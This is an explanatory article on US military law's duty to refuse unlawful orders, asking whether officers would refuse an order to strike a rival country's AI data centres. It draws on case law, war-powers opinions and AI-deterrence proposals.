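# Military officers' duty to refuse unlawful orders, and whether it would stop an attack on AI infrastructure

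## Who orders a strike, and why might AI data centres be the target?

The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a rule of military law in the United States and many other countries. Soldiers must normally obey their superiors, and armed forces can jail those who don't. But soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and can face trial for carrying them out. The rule is older than the Nuremberg trial of 1945 and 1946, but became famous there when Allied judges refused to accept obedience as a defence for the leaders of Nazi Germany.

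People also invoke the rule as a political safeguard. When someone worries that a president might start a war on a whim, a common answer is that the generals would refuse. Whether they would depends a good deal on the order. Strategists have begun to discuss one possible order, a strike on the data centres where another country trains its AI. No government has openly attacked a rival's data centres to slow its AI down, so there is no precedent, and most of the evidence about how officers respond to doubtful orders comes from American cases of other kinds.

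### From the president to the crew

In the United States, an order to attack another country starts with the president, who is commander in chief under the Constitution. By statute, it then goes to the secretary of defense (also called the secretary of war since September 2025), and then to a combatant commander, the four-star officer who runs US operations in a region or function. The head of Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii would most likely receive an order to bomb China, while an order for a cyberattack would more likely go to the head of Cyber Command.

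The order usually takes the form of a written "execute order", which the secretary approves on the president's authority. The combatant commander then turns it into tasks for the air, naval and other commanders below. In an air campaign, planners at an operations centre match targets to weapons, aircraft and times. Wing and squadron commanders assign the crews, who release the bombs or launch the missiles. A large operation involves thousands of people, most of whom see only their own part of it. A bomber crew will know the target's coordinates and what kind of building it is, but may know very little about why the president wants it destroyed.

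An order to use nuclear weapons takes a shorter route, designed for speed, and the president can give it without the secretary's agreement. Ordinary bombs can wreck a data centre, which is a large, unfortified building, so the slower route is the relevant one here. That route normally gives commanders and their lawyers some time to review the plan.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, is not in this chain of command. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, and federal law expressly denies the chairman command over any of the armed forces. This arrangement took its present form in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress wanted one clear line of responsibility from two civilians to the commander in the field, and it had long been wary of a single general who both outranked and commanded everyone else.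 Presidents can and do send their orders through the chairman, which gives the chairman a chance to argue but not a veto. If a chairman declined to pass an order on, the secretary could give it directly to the combatant commander.

### Two oaths

Everyone who joins the US armed forces swears to support and defend the Constitution "against all enemies, foreign and domestic" and to bear it true faith and allegiance. Enlisted personnel also promise to obey the orders of the president and of the officers appointed over them, according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal code. Officers do not promise to obey anyone, but swear to "well and faithfully discharge" the duties of their office, in the same words that civilian federal officials use.

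Officers and enlisted members are in much the same legal position, although commentators sometimes overstate the difference between their oaths. The officer's oath, unlike the enlisted one, contains no promise to obey the president, so a president can't quote it to a reluctant general. This omission also helps explain why many officers think they owe their loyalty to a constitution and not to a person. But an officer's commission, the document that confers the rank, directs its holder to follow the orders of the president and of other superiors acting under the law, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes a colonel who disobeys a lawful order just as it punishes a private. The enlisted promise is also limited, because it refers to the same code, which requires obedience only to lawful orders.

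### Three bodies of law that an order can break

"Unlawful" can mean several different things when the order is to bomb a building in another country.

The law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) covers whether a state may use force at all. Its main text, the United Nations Charter of 1945, forbids states to use force against one another except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments and scholars disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Many accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a preventive strike, which is aimed at a threat that is feared but not imminent. The dispute includes whether an attack on a rival's AI project could ever count as self-defence.

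The law of armed conflict governs how each side fights, whoever started the conflict. Its core rules are in the Geneva Conventions and in customary law that binds every state. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, must take precautions to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Domestic law also governs who may start a war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief, and the two branches have argued ever since about where one power ends and the other begins. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must generally end the operation after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department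 office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, has held under presidents of both parties that a president may order force without Congress if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. Many constitutional scholars reply that the framers left presidents only the power to repel sudden attacks. A one-night raid would end long before the 60-day limit, so in practice the dispute would be mainly about whether the raid fell short of "war" under OLC's test, and whether anyone could honestly expect a raid on a nuclear-armed country to stay small.

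An order can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a president orders a precise strike on a foreign army's isolated radar station without any claim of self-defence and without asking Congress. The bombing itself may comply fully with the law of armed conflict, but the decision to bomb would still violate the Charter and perhaps the Constitution. The pilot can see roughly what the bomb will hit but has much less information about the legal case for the war.

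### Why anyone would bomb a data centre

The most influential argument for treating AI projects as possible targets came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

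MAIM starts from the fear that one state will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, well before the others do. That state might use it to disarm or dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody. In both cases the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they could do so fairly easily. Each state can foresee this, so each should hold back from a bid for dominance. The three present MAIM partly as a policy for governments to adopt and partly as a description of the position AI powers are already in.

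The claim that AI is easy to sabotage rests on the amount of physical infrastructure it needs. Training a model can take a cluster of more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, and a single training run may soon draw a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes sites on this scale as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and cites the Iranian drones that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

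Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible attacks as a ladder. Espionage is the lowest rung, used to learn what the rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next: an insider tampers with the training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it, then strikes with bombs and missiles, and finally a wider war. They expected that states could usually get what they wanted from the lower rungs. Intelligence agencies would do much of that work, and their civilian staff are not subject to military law. An officer's duty to refuse therefore matters most near the top of the ladder, where an attack requires aircraft, ships and crews.

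Critics have most strongly questioned whether a state could tell when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists considerations on each side ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). IAPS's analysts expect that if AI improves over months or years, China would notice the trend in American progress in time to respond. A much faster rise could catch China unawares, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The analysts think a sudden jump, perhaps from a big algorithmic breakthrough, would be surprising given the steady progress so far, but they don't rule it out. Satellites would miss an algorithmic breakthrough because improvements in software aren't visible from above.

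Red lines are an even harder problem. In nuclear deterrence, a launch triggers retaliation, and both sides know what a launch is. Under MAIM, the trigger is a rival's "aggressive bid" for dominance, which a government has to infer from chip purchases, electricity use, intercepted messages and spies' reports. A data centre may serve ordinary customers in the morning and train a frontier model at night. No two governments have agreed where the line is, and a government that announced one would tell its rival how far it could safely go.

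It is also uncertain how decisive a lead in AI would be. IAPS analysts say that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. If they are right, falling behind in AI is less likely to be fatal, and the case for bombing a rival to prevent it is weaker. A raid also might not work, because it would destroy chips but a copy of the model may be stored elsewhere.

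These doubts seriously weaken the case that MAIM would be stable, but they give little reassurance that a strike won't happen. A leader who can't tell how far along the rival is, and who believes that being late means losing everything, has a reason to strike early on weak evidence.

### What the 2026 report on Chinese data centres proposes

The idea moved a step closer to planning on August 27, 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an influential Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. The study concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Stokes takes no position on whether AGI is coming, but assumes for the study that it is imminent or already here. He works through what Washington and Beijing might do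 before either has it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do.

The study ends with nine recommendations for US policymakers, none of which calls for bombing. The relevant one is to hold a kind of war game in which officials would work through what might lead Washington to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and how it might do so. The next is to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Others call for diplomatic channels with China on AI and a technically sophisticated way to track progress toward AGI, which suggests that Stokes doesn't think Washington has one now.

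The study includes military strikes among the options of a state that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes reasons that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also wants Washington to consider bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the system exists, and observes that conventional munitions would be enough. But he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The French technology site Developpez.com opens its account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, with that warning. Planners would have to work out which facilities to hit,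 with which weapons, and at what risk of a general war.

So Stokes wants the option studied and rehearsed, and wants Washington to consider using it in an extreme case. Some retellings, such as *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, wrongly present the study as a proposal to attack. Still, governments find it easier to use plans that already exist, and critics objected to the milder version as well. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in future.

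### The reckless order and the mistaken one

Hartung worries about a leader who understands the danger and goes ahead anyway. Advisers might tell a president that the evidence is weak and that China would probably retaliate, and the president might still order the strike because an election is near or because someone has said that this month is the last chance.

The other fear is that someone orders a strike in good faith on faulty intelligence. A week after the study came out, Stokes told an audience that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That is sensible, and a recent case shows how badly intelligence can fail. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model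 to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The finding was false, but the US military had quickly begun preparing to intercept the ship by force.

Somebody can at least search a ship's hold. The claim that a particular data centre is weeks away from producing AGI would be far harder to check, and under MAIM a state would have little time to check it. Some officers might know enough to tell a president that an order was reckless, but if the order rested on a false report, they would probably be relying on the same report.

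## When must an officer refuse an order?

No article of the Uniform Code of Military Justice explicitly requires soldiers to disobey unlawful orders, but the duty follows from two other rules. The code punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, and a soldier who commits an obvious crime can't escape punishment by citing an order. Refusing is therefore the only legally safe choice when a superior orders an obvious crime. The two rules give much less guidance when an order's legality is debatable.

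The Defense Department states the duty outright in its Law of War Manual. Members of the armed forces must refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of armed conflict, such as orders to fire on shipwrecked sailors or kill prisoners. But they don't have to screen orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume an order is lawful unless they know something specific to the contrary. The manual is official guidance and doesn't create crimes, so an officer's legal risk from refusing or obeying an order depends on the Uniform Code of Military Justice and the rules for military trials.

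### The officer who refuses

Article 90 of the code makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew of the order, knew who had given it and defied it on purpose. Article 92 covers general orders, regulations and other lawful orders, and an officer can violate it even by carelessly failing to comply. An officer who says they will disobey a future order hasn't yet disobeyed it. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers whose clients have doubts about an order, lists the maximum punishments under Article 90 as five years' confinement and expulsion with loss of all pay, or death in time of war. For Article 92, it lists two years' confinement for breaking a general order and six months for breaking most other orders.

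The Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rulebook for military trials, explains what makes an order lawful. The person who gives the order must have the authority to give it. The order must relate to military duty, which includes anything reasonably necessary to accomplish a mission, and it must not conflict with the recipient's own constitutional or statutory rights. Much of the case law concerns everyday life in the forces. Military courts have upheld an order that barred a Marine with narcolepsy from driving his own car and rejected one that made a serviceman report on his personal finances while on leave. These tests are mostly meant to protect the person who receives the order, not the people an attack would harm, and an order to destroy a building in another country would normally pass them.

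Judges also start by inferring that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so "at the subordinate's peril". The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, and the manual's example is an order to commit a crime.

*United States v. New* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, 2001) is the leading case on who decides whether an order is lawful. In 1995 the Army told Michael New, a medic, that his unit would join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia and wear the UN's blue beret and shoulder patch. New believed that the uniform would transfer his allegiance to the UN and that President Clinton had sent the troops illegally. He came to formation in his ordinary uniform, and refused again when given a second chance two hours later. A court-martial convicted him under Article 92 and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

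New argued on appeal that the panel, the military counterpart of a jury, should have decided whether the order was lawful. The trial judge had decided this himself and told the panel his ruling. The appeal court held that lawfulness is a question of law for the judge. It reasoned that if panels decided it, one might uphold an order vital to national security while another rejected the same order, with no way to review the result. Judge Sullivan thought the panel should have decided, but he would have upheld the conviction anyway because he thought the order lawful. In 2005 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces applied the same rule in another case when it found that a judge had made a prejudicial error by leaving the question to the panel.

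The ruling in New's case also put the burden of proof on the person who refuses. New had to show that the order was unlawful, and his own interpretation of the law, however sincere, was no defence. The court would not consider whether Clinton's deployment was constitutional, which is a serious problem for anyone who objects to a whole war. An officer who refuses is in effect predicting how a judge will rule months later. If the judge rules that the order was lawful, the judge will instruct the panel that it was, so the officer can't count on the sympathy of the fellow officers who sit on it.

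These rules may have a gap at the top of the chain of command. Article 90 covers orders from a superior commissioned officer, and the part of Article 92 on individual orders covers those from "a member of the armed forces". The president and the secretary of defense are civilians. In *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (2024), Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer who now teaches law, concludes that prosecutors could hardly use either provision against a four-star commander who refused a direct order from either of them. They would have to try dereliction of duty, conduct unbecoming an officer or a catch-all article about harm to discipline, and Maurer thinks each is a poor fit.

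This is one scholar's close reading, and a court might well reject it. Even if Maurer is right, the gap would protect only the combatant commander. Everyone below the commander receives the order from a superior officer, so Article 90 fully applies to them. A president can also remove a reluctant general without a court-martial and find a replacement who will comply.

### The officer who obeys

Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), someone accused of a crime can argue that they were obeying an order. This superior-orders defence succeeds unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The defence therefore fails for an officer who knew, even if the illegality was subtle, and for one who honestly didn't know if the illegality was obvious.

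When the defence of superior orders succeeds, it excuses the person without approving the act. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier on a lawful order is justified and has done nothing wrong. Carrying out an unlawful order is still wrong, but a court may decline to punish someone who couldn't reasonably have known the order was unlawful. A military court drew this distinction in the case of a dog handler who had used his dog to frighten prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq where guards abused detainees. It held that an unlawful order remains unlawful even if the person obeying it reasonably believes it is lawful.

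### Where the rule came from

American courts were dealing with the superior-orders defence long before it became known as the "Nuremberg defence". In 1804 the Supreme Court held a Navy captain, George Little, personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on President Adams's orders. The orders went further than Congress had allowed, and Little had to pay damages. The phrase "ordinary sense and understanding" comes from an 1866 murder case in Tennessee. The Army had adopted it by 1917, and it remains in Rule 916(d).

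International lawyers were once much more forgiving. Lassa Oppenheim's standard treatise of 1906 held that only the commander could be punished for a violation he had ordered. In Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), Charles Garraway, a British delegate to the conference that created the International Criminal Court, traces how this view changed. After the First World War, a German court tried members of a submarine crew over the killing of survivors from a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, in their lifeboats. The court accepted that subordinates can usually assume an order is legal, but it held that the crew should have refused this one because everyone knows that killing defenceless people in lifeboats is illegal.

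The Allies went further in 1945. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, superior orders could reduce a defendant's punishment but not free him from responsibility. Garraway traces the wording to a Soviet general, Iona Nikitchenko, who asked whether "major criminals" could properly be described as carrying out somebody's orders. The tribunal added in its judgment, which the history site PHDN reproduces, that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible".

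The Nuremberg Charter's rule was written for the leaders of Nazi Germany and was harder to apply to their subordinates. In the later High Command trial, American judges held that an officer could presume his orders were legal unless he had specific knowledge to the contrary. He was not criminally responsible for "a mere error in judgment as to disputable legal questions". War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* calls this passage the guiding principle behind the Pentagon's present approach. American doctrine today is therefore much more lenient toward subordinates than the Nuremberg Charter was.

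The most famous American test of the rule is the case of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai on 16 March 1968, met no resistance, and rounded up unarmed villagers. Calley ordered his men to shoot them and joined in. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973) records that one soldier, James Dursi, refused to fire and another, Robert Maples, refused to hand over his machine gun. Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had told the company to kill every living thing and later radioed an order to "waste" the detained villagers. Medina denied it. The court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people.

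On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that the "ordinary sense" test was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary sense, who might face death for disobeying an order in wartime and an equally severe penalty for obeying it. They proposed denying the defence only when the order's illegality would be plain to "the commonest understanding". Judge Quinn replied that the choice of test couldn't matter in this case. He agreed that nobody in the stress of combat could be expected to make "a refined legal judgment" on a disputed point, but said there was no dispute about killing infants and unresisting captives. Chief Judge Darden dissented and would have required proof that almost every member of the forces would have immediately recognised the order as unlawful, and that Calley himself should have, given his age, rank, intelligence and training.

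The court upheld the conviction, but Calley's punishment was much lighter than his original sentence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975) recounts that the court-martial gave him life and the commanding general at Fort Benning cut this to twenty years. President Nixon had him released from confinement the day after the sentence, and Calley spent most of his time in custody under house arrest. Even when an order is plainly unlawful, a soldier who obeys it can face much lighter punishment if the public or the president takes the soldier's side.

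Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is a compromise. It allows a defence of following orders only if the accused had a legal obligation to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is available mainly for war crimes. The United States never joined the court, though its delegates had pushed to keep some version of the defence. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, reads Article 33 as an excuse that never justifies the act, which matches the American distinction between excuse and justification.

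The court's judges first discussed Article 33 in the trial of Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that occupied Timbuktu. They gave it three pages of an 822-page judgment and held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist or contribute to it. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign office, objects in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* that someone who arranges supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to judge an order than the person who carries it out.

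### Four cases

The table shows an officer's legal exposure under American law for obeying or refusing lawful and unlawful orders.

| Order and response | Legal exposure |
|---|---|
| Lawful, obeyed | None. The order justifies the act. |
| Lawful, refused | Conviction under Article 90 or 92, with up to five years' confinement in peacetime under Article 90. |
| Unlawful, obeyed | Trial for the crime itself, such as murder, if the officer knew the order was unlawful or any sensible person would have known. Otherwise Rule 916(d) excuses the officer. |
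| Unlawful, refused | No crime, provided that the judge agrees the order was unlawful. The officer may have to go through a trial to find out. |

The risks in the two lower rows depend heavily on how obvious the illegality is. A captain who obeys an order to shoot prisoners could be convicted of murder, while refusing carries little legal risk. If the order is unlawful for a reason that competent lawyers dispute, the captain risks little by obeying and a lot by refusing.

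Suppose a colonel thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a strike order is unlawful, while government lawyers insist that it is lawful. If the colonel obeys and the order turns out to be unlawful, the defence in Rule 916(d) will probably still apply, because a strong suspicion isn't knowledge. If the colonel refuses, there is a 30 per cent chance that the refusal was a crime, because believing that an order is probably unlawful is no defence if it turns out to be lawful. A colonel who cared only about staying out of prison would therefore obey, even at 90 per cent, though many officers care about more than that.

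Before the 2020 election, Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military justice at Yale Law School, warned in Just Security's *Wrestling with Legal and Illegal Orders in the Military in the Months Ahead* that, unless the case is very clear, a soldier who disobeys "may be rolling the dice". A summary of an issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that nobody should expect military disobedience to save the country from orders that are merely unwise or legally contested.

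A written warning from a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders, might weaken an officer's defence by turning suspicion that an order is unlawful into knowledge. A favourable opinion from the Justice Department would strengthen the defence. Soon after his second inauguration, President Trump issued an executive order under which only the president and the attorney general can interpret the law authoritatively for the executive branch. On that view, officers who trust the attorney general over their own reading of the law are following the proper procedure.

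Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* describes critics' fear that some service members will conclude that no presidential order can be unlawful. It also cites the Supreme Court's 2024 decision giving presidents broad immunity from prosecution, and Trump's record of pardoning service members accused or convicted of war crimes. Most scholars think a president's immunity doesn't extend to the troops. A pardon is the more practical worry, because it could remove the threat of an American trial even for an obvious crime.

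### Would a definition help?

In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging service members and intelligence staff to refuse illegal orders. "Our laws are clear," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Trump accused the six of seditious conspiracy. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, rejects that accusation but thinks Kelly was only partly right about the law. Neither the Uniform Code of Military Justice nor the Manual for Courts-Martial exactly defines an unlawful order. The profession expects officers to refuse such orders, but the code doesn't make obeying one a separate offence, so a soldier who shoots a prisoner on orders faces trial for the killing.

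Maurer drafted a statute to fill both gaps. Under his Article 90a, an order would be unlawful if it met any one of five conditions:

- It directs a crime or a violation of any other federal law, US treaty or state law.
- It conflicts with the recipient's statutory or constitutional rights.
- It exceeds the authority of the person giving it.
- It is contrary to the Constitution, including the division of powers between the branches of government.
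- It isn't clear, specific and narrowly drawn to accomplish a valid military purpose.

A second new article, 90b, would make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly issue an unlawful order, or to pass one on knowing it was unlawful. An addition to Article 92 would make failing to disobey an unlawful order a form of dereliction of duty. Maurer would keep the inference of lawfulness, but a subordinate could no longer base it solely on the superior's rank, the task being routine or trust in the superior's judgment. Leaders with serious doubts about an order would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that it was lawful, including asking a judge advocate where practicable.

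Fidell had considered the same idea in 2020 and thought it unnecessary. Military law was "probably as clear as it can be", he wrote, given how unpredictable operations are and how many people can give orders. He advised soldiers with serious doubts to consult a lawyer if there was time, or to ask a more senior officer to countermand the order.

Fidell's argument about disputed orders is stronger than Maurer's. Maurer says his amendments would add only clarity, but his definition covers every US treaty, including the United Nations Charter, and the disputed constitutional division of war powers. A bomber pilot who read the definition would know that an order breaching the Charter was unlawful, but would still not know whether the order they had received breached it.

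The draft is more useful against officers who pass orders down. Article 90b wouldn't cover the president or the defense secretary, because they are civilians and aren't subject to the code, but it would cover a general who forwarded their order knowing it was unlawful. That general has lawyers, a staff and usually more time than the crew. Maurer doesn't expect Trump to sign such a law, and offers the draft as a template for when the politics are more favorable.

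## May an officer refuse to take part in an illegal war?

American law does not require officers to refuse to fight merely because a war is illegal, and courts have so far declined to recognise a right to refuse on that ground. The duty to refuse covers only orders to commit crimes. A president who starts a war without Congress's approval, or in breach of the United Nations Charter, may well be breaking the law, but the pilots and planners who carry out the president's orders are normally committing no crime.

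### Unlawful orders that direct no crime

Rachel VanLandingham (2026), a retired Air Force lawyer, gives the clearest account of this gap in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs*, written days after the United States went to war with Iran without a vote in Congress. She thinks that war is unconstitutional, and that invading Greenland without Congress's approval would be too, but she concludes that nobody would have a duty to disobey either order. In practice, she argues, the duty covers only orders to commit crimes, such as killing a sleeping detainee. Bombing Danish soldiers in Greenland wouldn't be such a crime, because the law of armed conflict applies to both sides in the same way, whoever started the war. A pilot who kills enemy troops in an illegal war therefore isn't a murderer.

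There is a practical reason to keep the two bodies of law apart. If the law treated every soldier on the aggressor's side as a murderer, those soldiers would have little more to lose by killing prisoners. Each side also usually says that the other is the aggressor.

Even if VanLandingham is right that officers don't have to refuse to fight an illegal war, they might still be allowed to. Article 90 punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, so in theory someone who refuses an order that is unlawful for any reason should be acquitted. But judges often decline to decide whether a war is constitutional, because they think that is a matter for Congress and the president. VanLandingham thinks military courts have mistaken this reluctance for a finding that the order was lawful. The officer then loses the case without any court having examined whether the war was legal.

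### Watada and Smith

First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq with his brigade in June 2006. He argued that the war was illegal and that taking part would make him an accomplice to war crimes. Marjorie Cohn (2007) recounts in *Mistrial at Court Martial* that the judge barred her and other defence experts from testifying about the war's illegality.

The trial then ended in a mistrial for a different reason. Watada had signed an agreement admitting that he hadn't deployed, but still pleaded not guilty. According to JURIST's *Mistrial declared in court-martial of US Army officer opposing Iraq war* (2007), the judge thought the agreement was enough to find him guilty, rejected it and declared a mistrial. A federal judge later barred a second trial on most of the charges as double jeopardy, and JURIST's *DOJ drops appeal seeking second court-martial for Iraq war objecter* (2009)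 reports that the government dropped its appeal. Watada avoided prison, but no court accepted his argument about the war, so his case gives later objectors very little legal support.

In May 2016 Captain Nathan Smith, who had not disobeyed any order, asked a federal court to declare the war against Islamic State illegal. He was an intelligence officer in Kuwait working on the campaign, and he strongly supported it. But he believed that President Obama had needed new approval from Congress after 60 days, and that the 2001 and 2002 authorisations the government relied on didn't cover Islamic State.

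In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Smith's suit. Smith had cited the 1804 case of Captain Little to argue that officers must disobey orders Congress hasn't authorised. The judge replied that making Little pay damages for an illegal seizure was very different from requiring officers to disobey. She found it well settled that officers have "no right, let alone a duty" to disobey orders because they doubt that Congress authorised the wider campaign. Her authorities included a 1995 ruling against Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor who had refused to serve in the Gulf War. In that ruling, the military appeal court held that the Nuremberg defence covers individual acts in wartime and "does not apply to the Government's decision to wage war".

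Kollar-Kotelly also reasoned that any violation of the War Powers Resolution was Obama's, so Smith could obey orders without breaking the law and had suffered no injury that a court could remedy. She did not rule out a suit by a different plaintiff, because judges during the Vietnam War had let soldiers sue over the danger to their lives or the loss of their liberty. Smith had claimed neither harm and wanted to keep fighting with a clear conscience.

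VanLandingham quotes the ruling without mentioning that the D.C. Circuit vacated Kollar-Kotelly's order in *Smith v. Trump* (2018). The appeal judges found the case moot because Smith had left the Army. Kollar-Kotelly's opinion therefore has no force as precedent, but the older rulings she relied on still stand and are enough to defeat most objectors.

### "War in the constitutional sense"

When an officer doubts a war's legality, OLC will often have already approved it. OLC asks whether the operation serves an important national interest and falls short of "war". Scott Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026) explains that OLC usually reserves that word for prolonged and substantial fighting that puts US forces at significant risk.

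The limit on "war" comes from a 1994 opinion on sending troops to Haiti, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. OLC's lawyers look at what kind of forces the president will use, who the opponent is, how many people may die and whether the fighting could spread. Neither Congress nor the courts have ratified the test. The national-interest requirement hardly constrains a president, because government lawyers are in no position to overrule the president's view of the national interest.

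In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved the operation in advance, and the department released a redacted copy of the opinion ten days after the operation. Its main conclusion was that the operation did not amount to war in the constitutional sense (Pompilio 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*).

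OLC's opinion on the Venezuelan operation stretched its earlier opinions a good deal. OLC had stressed that no bombardment would precede the troops in Haiti, and that no ground invasion would follow the bombing of Libya it approved in 2011. The Venezuelan operation had both bombing and ground troops, with more than 150 aircraft and as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. OLC's lawyers reasoned that even losing the whole strike force would not amount to the sustained casualties of a war in the constitutional sense, and compared the risk with the 40,934 casualties they gave for Vietnam. On the danger of a wider war, they wrote that officials had "assured" them there was no contingency plan for a substantial and sustained operation.

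Critics in Just Security object that this reasoning rewards a president for failing to plan. They are right, and OLC took the opposite approach in 2018, when it treated careful planning to avoid escalation as a point in favour of strikes on Syria. But the objection gives an officer little help while OLC's opinion stands. The opinion's most useful passage for officers, quoted in WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), is a warning that troops can still use force unlawfully during an operation the president had authority to launch.

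A president who wanted approval for a raid on Chinese data centres could point out that the raid needed no ground troops. The president could also assure the Office of Legal Counsel that nobody was planning a larger war, an assurance the office accepted on Venezuela.

### What Congress's votes on Iran changed

Congress made a rare attempt to overrule a president during the Iran war. The fighting began on 28 February 2026, and the 60-day limit expired on 1 May. That day, the administration told Congress that hostilities had "terminated". Senate Democrats disputed the claim and asked for the OLC opinion behind it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

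On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct Trump to withdraw US forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. The Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution of this kind, which does not go to the president for signature and may have no legal effect.

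The War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw forces if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law, because Congress can create new legal obligations only through measures it presents to the president. Most lawyers think the same reasoning invalidates the war-powers provision, though Al-Monitor (2026) reports that legal experts considered the question unsettled. The White House said the vote on the Iran resolution had no legal force and that the War Powers Resolution was itself unconstitutional. The measure's sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted in Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) that the measure was binding. The day after the vote, according to an opinion article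 in Common Dreams, the Senate rejected a separate resolution that would have had the force of law if enacted.

The vote probably didn't make it unlawful to fight, but it might have helped an objector in court. Anderson points out that OLC's theory relies heavily on Congress having gone along with past presidents, and that some judges have said they would be more willing to hear a war-powers case if Congress and the president were in open conflict. Just Security noted at the time that Kollar-Kotelly had stressed the lack of such a conflict in Smith's case. An officer who refused to bomb Iran after 23 June could have told a judge that there now was one, although the Senate's second vote would have weakened the argument. Congress would have to vote before a one-night raid on a data centre for the vote to make any difference.

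### A crime that only leaders can commit

Starting an illegal war is a crime under international law, called a crime against peace at Nuremberg and aggression today. The Rome Statute, as amended in 2010, limits the crime to manifest violations of the UN Charter by people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. It applies only to such leaders because soldiers don't choose their country's wars and seldom know enough to judge them.

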